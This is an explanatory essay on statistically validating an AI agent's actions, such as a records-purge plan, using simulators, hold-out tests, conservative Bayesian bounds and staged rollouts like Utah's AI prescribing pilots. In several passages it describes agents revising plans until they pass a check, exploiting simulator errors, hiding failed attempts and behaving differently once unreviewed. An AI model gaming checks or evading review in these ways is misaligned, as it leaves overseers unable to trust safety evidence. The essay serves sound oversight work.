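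In a dry run, the company runs the new plan itself on a live database but replaces the delete command with one that only lists the records the plan would have deleted. This tests the plan on real data and with real response times. In the earlier four-step example, the plan selected an active customer's record in a tenth of runs, and a loss could happen only after such a selection. If dry runs confirm that figure, the company needs to show only that at most 1 in 1,000 of those selections leads to a loss.

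That takes about 3,000 clean tests instead of 30,000, and the company can run them in a disposable copy of the whole system, starting from the selections that the dry runs found. The reduction assumes that the copy behaves like the live system once deletion begins and that no loss can occur without a wrong selection. A sudden loss like the one at PocketOS would violate the second assumption.

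## Correcting for plans that were revised until they passed

The bounds so far hold for a plan that the company chose before seeing any test results. But a blocked plan often goes back to the agent, which proposes another, as in the revision loop that Chen and colleagues built into SafePred. If the company keeps whichever plan passes, that plan's clean runs are weaker evidence than the same number on a plan fixed in advance.

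### The luckiest of twenty plans

Suppose the agent offers 20 plans, each of which destroys live records in 5 runs out of 10,000, five times the tolerated rate. Each has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 runs. If the company tests every plan on its own set of runs, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.223)^20 = 99.4%.

Selection also makes the stated confidence too high. If all 20 plans had a harm rate just above 1 in 1,000, each would have a 5% chance of passing, but there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The company would then report an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 for a plan whose harm rate exceeds it.

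Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is too favourable on average. To see why, let c be the plan with the lowest estimated harm rate and b the plan that is truly safest. The estimate for c is no higher than the estimate for b, and the true rate of c is no lower than that of b. Therefore

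(estimate − true rate) for c ≤ (estimate − true rate) for b.

The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or less. The chosen plan therefore tends to look safer than it is. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same effect in robot policies trained in simulation and calls it "simulation optimization bias".

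The bias grows slowly with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. The estimate for the option that scores best is too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average with three options and by 1.54 with ten.

Positively correlated errors reduce the bias because the estimates for the options then tend to be too high or too low together. Suppose all 20 purge plans share a fault that always shows on the same databases. If the company tests them all on the same 3,000 databases, they pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one passes is 22% instead of 99.4%.

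### Trying again until something passes

The agent may instead propose one plan at a time. Suppose the check wrongly passes 20% of unsafe plans, and every plan the agent can generate for a job is unsafe. The probability that at least one plan passes in ten independent attempts is still 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

Usually some of the proposals are safe. Suppose 5% are unsafe and the check passes 95% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 9,025 are safe and pass, and 100 are unsafe and pass, so 1.1% of the passed plans are unsafe. Drawing new proposals until one passes does not change this share, because each proposal comes from the same mix and faces the same check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a proposal is good and accepted with probability a, and accepted with probability s, then N proposals produce a good accepted one with probability

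(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1, but the result can never exceed a/s, which is 98.9% here.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already pointed out this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a study of models that rewrite a program until it passes its tests. They also found that programs that passed on later attempts were more often wrong, because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so most of the remaining tasks are hard. In their illustration, based on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the chance of writing a correct program on each attempt is 87% for easy tasks and 13% for the others. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, wrong programs make up 16% of those that pass on the first attempt, 42% on the second and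 62% on the fifth.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They judged 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts to pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Language-model judges found far fewer of these errors, between 7% and 24%.

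Client databases probably differ in difficulty too. Suppose that every plan the agent proposes is unsafe for 4% of clients, and only 1% of its plans are unsafe for the rest. About 5% of first proposals are still unsafe, and 1.1% of the plans that pass on the first attempt are unsafe, as before. But the share rises to 11% for plans that pass on the second attempt and 63% on the third. If the agent keeps trying until it has a passing plan for every job, 4.2% of jobs end up with an unsafe one. If the company hands a job to a person after two failures, it hands over 2.9% of jobs, and only 1.7% of the plans that passed are unsafe.

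The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm a mistake does. Stroebl and colleagues calculated it for four models on a set of programming tasks, ignoring the cost of computation. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model. When the harm was great enough, it was better not to use the model at all, and irreversible losses may well be that large.

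### When the agent learns what passes

Independent attempts don't change the check's accuracy, but feedback can reduce it. If the agent learns from the rejection explanations to write unsafe plans that pass 90% of the time, 450 of the 500 unsafe proposals pass, and the unsafe share of passed plans rises from 1.1% to 4.7%, compared with 5% if there were no check.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the same distinction for training AI models. In its example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. A developer who discards each failed model and starts again with another random idea ends up with an aligned model 50% of the time. If misaligned models can easily learn to pass the test, a developer who trains the model to pass it probably gets an aligned one only 10%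 of the time. The post derives the 50% figure mathematically but presents the last figure as a judgement about how training would go.

Feedback can also remove faults. If the explanations reduced unsafe proposals from 5% to 1%, then even if 90% of those passed, only 0.9% of passed plans would be unsafe. The company cannot tell from a rising pass rate whether the agent is fixing its plans or just getting better at passing the simulation.

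A more capable agent may get unsafe plans past a check without any feedback. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a set of basic tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The 20% figure, like a grader's recall, may therefore not hold for a new model.

### Plans that exploit a simulator's errors

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this kind of failure directly in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. Their planners searched for actions that a world model predicted would reach a goal. The main planner used the cross-entropy method, which drew 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted scores, drew 300 more that resembled those, and repeated this 30 times. The researchers then ran each round's plan in the task's actual environment.

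In a task of moving through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even as the predicted cost kept falling. The failing plans exploited mismatches between recorded positions and images in the training data. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%.

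On the door task, the world model's predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones hardly better than guessing. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped on that task, but on a task with a robot arm it did not change the share of solved problems that the planner lost. In the robot arm task, the model mispredicted a sequence made up of ordinary actions.

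Stronger search does not always make planners overestimate their returns more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the returns predicted by several planners with those they received. All of them overestimated by nearly the same amount, and a planner that combined gradient-based search with random sampling was no more optimistic than sampling alone. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for driverless cars, helps explain why results differ. The loss from choosing the wrong plan depends on the model's errors for only two candidates, the one chosen and the best one. Search is therefore harmful when it reaches plans that the model overrates, typically ones its training data did not cover. The model can be badly wrong about the selected plan even if it is accurate for nearly all the others.

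Some errors of this kind will almost always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the true environment. It proves that, apart from degenerate cases, any model that does not rank policies exactly as the true environment would is exploitable once the set of policies is large enough. The proof does not show how much worse the wrongly preferred policy is, or how likely a planner is to find it.

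### Fresh runs after the last revision

The standard protection is a hold-out test. After the last revision, the company freezes the plan and runs it on databases that played no part in writing or choosing it. If none of 29,956 such runs causes harm, the simulated harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, however many plans the agent tried before. Screening 20 plans with 3,000 runs each and then testing one this way takes about 90,000 runs.

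A revised plan has to be tested on new databases as well as new random choices. Suppose a plan loses records on 5 databases in 10,000, and the company retests every revision on the same 3,000. One or two of these will typically show the fault. If the agent learns which ones and adds exceptions for those clients, the revised plan will pass that test every time, although its harm rate has hardly changed. A fresh set of 3,000 databases would reveal the fault 78% of the time, and a fresh set of 29,956 would almost certainly reveal it. The company may have few unused databases left by then, so it should set some aside before the agent starts.

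A hold-out test can also use stricter grading than the agent faced during revision. Stroebl and colleagues selected programs with one set of tests and graded them with a much larger set. They note that the errors they found "would have been invisible" if they had also used the first set for grading.

Fresh runs remove the effect of lucky sampling, but they repeat every error in the simulator. Suppose the agent's first plan loses records in 5 of 10,000 runs, both in simulation and in reality. After the check blocks it, the agent revises the plan to send the records to an outside archive that never fails in simulation but loses them once in 500 real purges. The simulated harm rate is now zero, and even a billion fresh simulated runs would show no losses, although the real rate has quadrupled.

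Revision also affects the limits on simulator error in the previous section. A total variation distance or miss rate measured on earlier plans may be far too low for a plan that the agent revised against the simulator. The company should use the final plan in its paired runs or dry runs.

### Counting the attempts

If the company cannot run a hold-out test, it can correct for the number of candidate plans. To keep the overall risk of a wrong bound at 5%, it divides 5% by that number and uses the result as the allowed risk for each plan's bound.

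| Plans tested | Upper bound from 3,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 29,956 |
| 20 | 1 in 500 | 59,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 99,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 180 | 168,000 |

The number of runs per plan grows slowly, but the company may have to run this longer test on many plans. With 20 plans, the total could reach 1.2 million runs. The correction works if the company finalizes all the plans before testing any of them, or uses fresh runs for every attempt, but it fails if the agent sees detailed results and the company retests on the same databases.

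Hold-out tests need the same correction. Testing a revised plan on a new hold-out set after the first plan fails counts as a second attempt. With three hold-out tests at a 5% risk each, the chance that an unacceptable plan passes one of them can reach 14%. A company that does not know how many tests it will need can allow a 2.5% risk for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving it, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first test then takes 36,900 clean runs, and each later one takes about 6,900 more than the one before.

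These corrections require a complete count of attempts, including abandoned ones. Keeping a log takes very little effort, but the simulator should record every run automatically, because an agent with access to the simulator could test dozens of plans and submit only the last. The log can also be used to identify jobs that needed several attempts and should be reviewed more closely.

### A second simulator

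To catch plans that exploit a simulator's errors, the company needs evidence from a source with different errors. Suppose it builds a second simulator, never lets the agent learn from it, and requires every plan to pass both. The second simulator also passes 95% of safe plans and 20% of unsafe ones. If the two simulators make independent errors, the unsafe share among passed plans falls from 4.7% to 1.0%. If the second simulator passes every unsafe plan that passed the first, it catches no additional unsafe plans, and the share is 5.0%. Either way, the two checks together block about 10% of safe plans instead of 5%, and the company must pay to build and maintain another simulator.

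Different checkers often make the same errors. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges that each accepted, on average, about half of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had made errors independently and equally often. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote of nine slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, where the judges shared fewer errors, the same change cut that share by a quarter. Shared training data can cause shared errors, as Wang and colleagues warn, so two language models trained on the same database manuals are a weaker combination than one language model and a copy of the real software.

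A different check can require much less computation than a second simulator. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer which actions would have produced the states the world model predicted. If the inferred actions did not match the planned ones, the planner penalized the plan. Success on the door task rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer.

Because the planner searched for plans that satisfied this network, the network was no longer independent evidence about them. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* describes the same trade-off in model training, where developers do better to train on some measures and keep others for testing. The purge company could let its agent learn from a quick language-model simulator and keep the full copy of the database software for the final test.

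## Combining a passed check with prior evidence and supervised real runs

The company always has evidence about a plan besides the simulated check. It knows how its database limits deletions, who reviewed the plan and how earlier purges went. Bayesian statistics can measure how much this knowledge adds. The method starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible harm rate before the test, and updates those probabilities with the test results.

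### Predicting the next runs from the clean ones

Suppose the company has no other knowledge and treats every harm rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, Bayes' theorem weights each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance that it would have produced that record. The chance that the next m runs are also clean is the weighted average of (1 − p)^m:

∫(1 − p)^(n + m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

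With 3,000 clean runs and 10,000 purges a year, the chance of a year without a loss is 3,001/13,001, or about 23%, even if the simulator is perfect. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 190,000 clean runs.

If m equals n, the formula gives almost exactly one half. Littlewood and Strigini derived the equivalent result for hours of operation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Software that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. Without prior knowledge, an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure.

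The uniform prior is very pessimistic about the purge plan. It implies that, before the test, there was a 50% chance that the plan would destroy live records in more than half its runs. The company surely has reason to expect a lower failure rate, but it has to justify how much lower.

### What the other evidence has to supply

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong the prior must be when the test is short. In their example, the software must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers have observed a thousand hours without a failure. Under one prior that gives this result, the chance was already 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

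They also considered a developer's track record. If a method has produced n acceptable products out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next product is acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is about 92%. The formula assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

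The purge company would need about 300,000 real runs without harm, or 30 years of purges, to show with 95% confidence that one earlier plan had a harm rate of at most 1 in 100,000. Strong prior confidence would therefore have to come mainly from the system's design. For example, the company could configure the database to block any deletion unless the record has a valid date more than three years old, and test that rule separately.

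Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good track record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. They noted that, for safety-critical software, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry never allowed an assumed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, which is also the company's tolerated rate.

### Taking the least favourable prior

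Few people can justify a complete prior. The company might be able to defend the statement "we are 90% confident that the harm rate is at most 1 in 100,000", but not a particular way of distributing the other 10% among higher rates. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the lowest confidence after the test across all priors consistent with the stated belief.

Suppose the company wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, prove that the least favourable prior puts all the probability on two rates. The 90% goes at exactly 1 in 100,000, because a lower rate would explain the clean runs better and so raise confidence. The 10% goes just above 1 in 10,000, where the plan is unacceptable but clean runs are least able to expose it. After n clean runs, the confidence is

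0.9 × 0.99999^n / (0.9 × 0.99999^n + 0.1 × 0.9999^n).

This is 92% after 3,000 runs and 99.3% after 30,000. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of prior confidence.

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 after 3,000 clean runs | After 30,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 62% | 57,100 |
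| 50% | 57% | 94% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 92% | 99.3% | 8,300 |

The company's 3,000 runs raise a 90% belief by only two percentage points. If the company assumed that unacceptable plans typically fail once in 1,000 runs, its confidence would rise to 99.4%, but most of that increase would come from the assumption.

With these prior beliefs, no number of clean runs supports a bound below 1 in 100,000. If the company based its 90% prior partly on the 3,000 simulated runs, it can't count those runs again as new evidence.

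The least favourable prior depends on the claim, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out. If the company instead wants to predict a year without a loss, the least favourable place for the 10% is a loss rate of about 1 in 6,200 runs. A plan with that rate often passes 3,000 runs but usually causes a loss within 10,000. The chance of a year without a loss is then at least 86%, compared with 23% under the uniform prior.

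### Uses for driverless cars and AI models

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the road-testing problem that Kalra and Paddock had studied. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that a test would require 275 million fatality-free miles. This falls to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that driverless cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million with 10% prior confidence. Including low prior confidence in the calculation can therefore make the test longer.

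*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. Such a monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that if the records do not distinguish between these failures, even an attempt to use the data conservatively can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

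Two papers on language models use similar methods. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* uses ranges of priors instead of a single one. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses ordinary Bayesian inference on repeated runs. In one test, an agent answered 17 of 27 web-search questions in a single run, but the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was six. Both successes and failures are common in such data, so the choice of prior matters much less than it does after 3,000 runs without a failure.

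### When the simulator cannot show the fault

These calculations treat simulated runs as if they were real. Suppose the company assigns a 10% probability to the plan being unacceptable, and 2 of those 10 percentage points are for faults that never appear in simulation, such as the invoice deletions that happen only in the real database. The company's confidence that the real harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000 then changes as follows.

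| Clean simulated runs | If the simulator can show every fault | With a 2% prior chance of a fault it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| 30,000 | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 69% |

Confidence falls in the last row because a plan with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 should cause about three losses in 300,000 runs, whereas a simulator that cannot show the fault would produce none. An extremely long clean record therefore makes it more likely that the simulator is missing something. If the company could justify believing that good plans never cause a loss, confidence would instead level off at about 98%.

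*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly a safety assessment can fail. It is therefore reasonable to reserve some probability for a mistake in the assessment, and only evidence from outside the simulator can reduce that probability.

### Starting with a few real runs

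Instead of blocking the plan, the company can approve it for fewer than 10,000 real runs a year. If the upper bound on the real harm rate is u, b real runs cause at most b × u losses on average. With a perfect simulator, 3,000 clean simulated runs give a bound of 1 in 1,000, so the company can make about 1,000 real runs a year and stay within its limit of one expected loss. If differences between simulation and reality raise the bound to 1.1%, it can make about 90.

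Clean real runs then justify more real runs. If the company starts at 1,000 runs a year and adds each year's clean runs to its total, it reaches 10,000 runs a year after eight years. Even a plan ten times safer than required would have a 24% chance of causing a loss in that time.

Prior confidence can speed this up. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts from the probability that a system has no dangerous fault and uses the least favourable prior for everything else. The table applies its results to the purge plan after 1,000 clean real runs.

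| Prior confidence that the plan can never cause a loss | Further real runs with at least a 95% chance of no loss |
|---|---|
| 7% | 40 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
| 93% | 10,000 |

These are numbers of runs, so faster expansion uses them up sooner. With 90% prior confidence, one clean year supports three more years of constant use, but only one more year if use has grown steadily from zero and continues to grow at the same pace. Each new batch also carries a risk of up to 5%, so the combined risk over ten batches could be up to 40%.

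Small batches also limit the damage from a common fault. If a plan destroys live records on one database in 100, running it on 10,000 databases at once causes about 100 losses. If the company runs it on 100 at a time and stops after any batch with a loss, it can expect between one and two losses on average. This works only if the company discovers any loss before starting the next batch.

Making steps reversible gives the company more time to catch mistakes. The plan could hide records instead of deleting them, and a separate job could erase them 90 days later. If the company found and reversed nine out of ten mistakes in those 90 days, a bound of 1 in 1,000 on irreversible losses would fall to 1 in 10,000. This works only if the agent has no permission to erase the hidden records or the backups itself. Otherwise, it could still cause a sudden loss like the one at PocketOS.

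### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is using a staged schedule for an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. The state's pilot with the company Nolla Health began in autumn 2026 and has three stages of physician review, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the stages are:

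1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

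The schedule also limits what the system can do. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, cannot prescribe oral medication and does not treat severe acne. Nolla also had prior evidence from earlier cases, in which clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

These limits matter because there are too few patients to rule out rare harms. After 100 clean cases, the upper bound on the rate of serious adverse events is about 3%, and after 500 it is still about 0.6%, or 1 in 170. A system that causes such an event once in 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of completing 500 without one. In the third stage, an error that causes no noticeable side effect has only about a 10% chance of being reviewed, so 5,000 prescriptions give about as much evidence on such errors as 500 fully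 reviewed ones.

Another Utah pilot uses larger stages. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 requests to Legion's prescription-renewal system in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. Agreement must exceed 98% in the first stage and 99% in the second. Even 1,250 cases without a serious harm would leave an upper bound of about 0.24% on the rate of serious harm.

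### How human approval changes the harm rate

When a person must approve each run, the outcomes measure the agent and the reviewer together. If the agent alone would cause harm at a rate p, and the reviewer stops a share r of the harmful runs, the observed harm rate is

p × (1 − r).

Suppose reviewers stop 90% of the AI's harmful prescriptions. If no harmful prescription reaches a patient in a hundred cases, the upper bound on the rate for the AI and reviewers together is 3%, but the rate for the AI alone could be almost 30%. Once reviewers no longer approve prescriptions in advance, the risk to patients could rise tenfold even if the AI doesn't change.

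The runs that reviewers reject provide the missing evidence, so the purge company should record each one and check in simulation whether it would have caused a loss. If it would have, the company should count it as harmful when estimating the rate of harmful runs without approval. The company still has to allow for harmful runs that the reviewer missed and nobody noticed.

An agreement rate alone does not provide this information. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the other five could be matters of taste or dangerous errors. Salako and Muhammad found the same problem in records that do not distinguish between types of failure. Disagreement may also reflect differences between physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months of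 Utah's pilot of Doctronic, another prescription-renewal system. The State of Utah reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

### Changes between stages

Adding up clean runs from different stages assumes that the harm rate stays the same. During the Doctronic pilot, Utah removed one drug from the approved list and clarified the process for others. Such changes may well make the system safer, but they also mean that the earlier cases came from a slightly different system.

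The purge company might begin with small clients whose databases it knows well, then move to larger clients with more imports. The agent's developer might update the model, or the agent might behave differently once it detects that nobody reviews its commands. Bishop and colleagues consider their method suitable for many vehicles that do limited tasks in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, but suitable for cars sold to the public only in much more restricted cases.

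If the company can put an upper limit on how much a change raises the harm rate, it can keep part of its earlier evidence. For example, if the new rate is at most five times the old one, 1,000 clean runs from before the change count as about 200. If the change introduces a new way to lose records, the company has no such limit and the earlier runs give no evidence about that kind of loss, so it should return to small batches and human approval.
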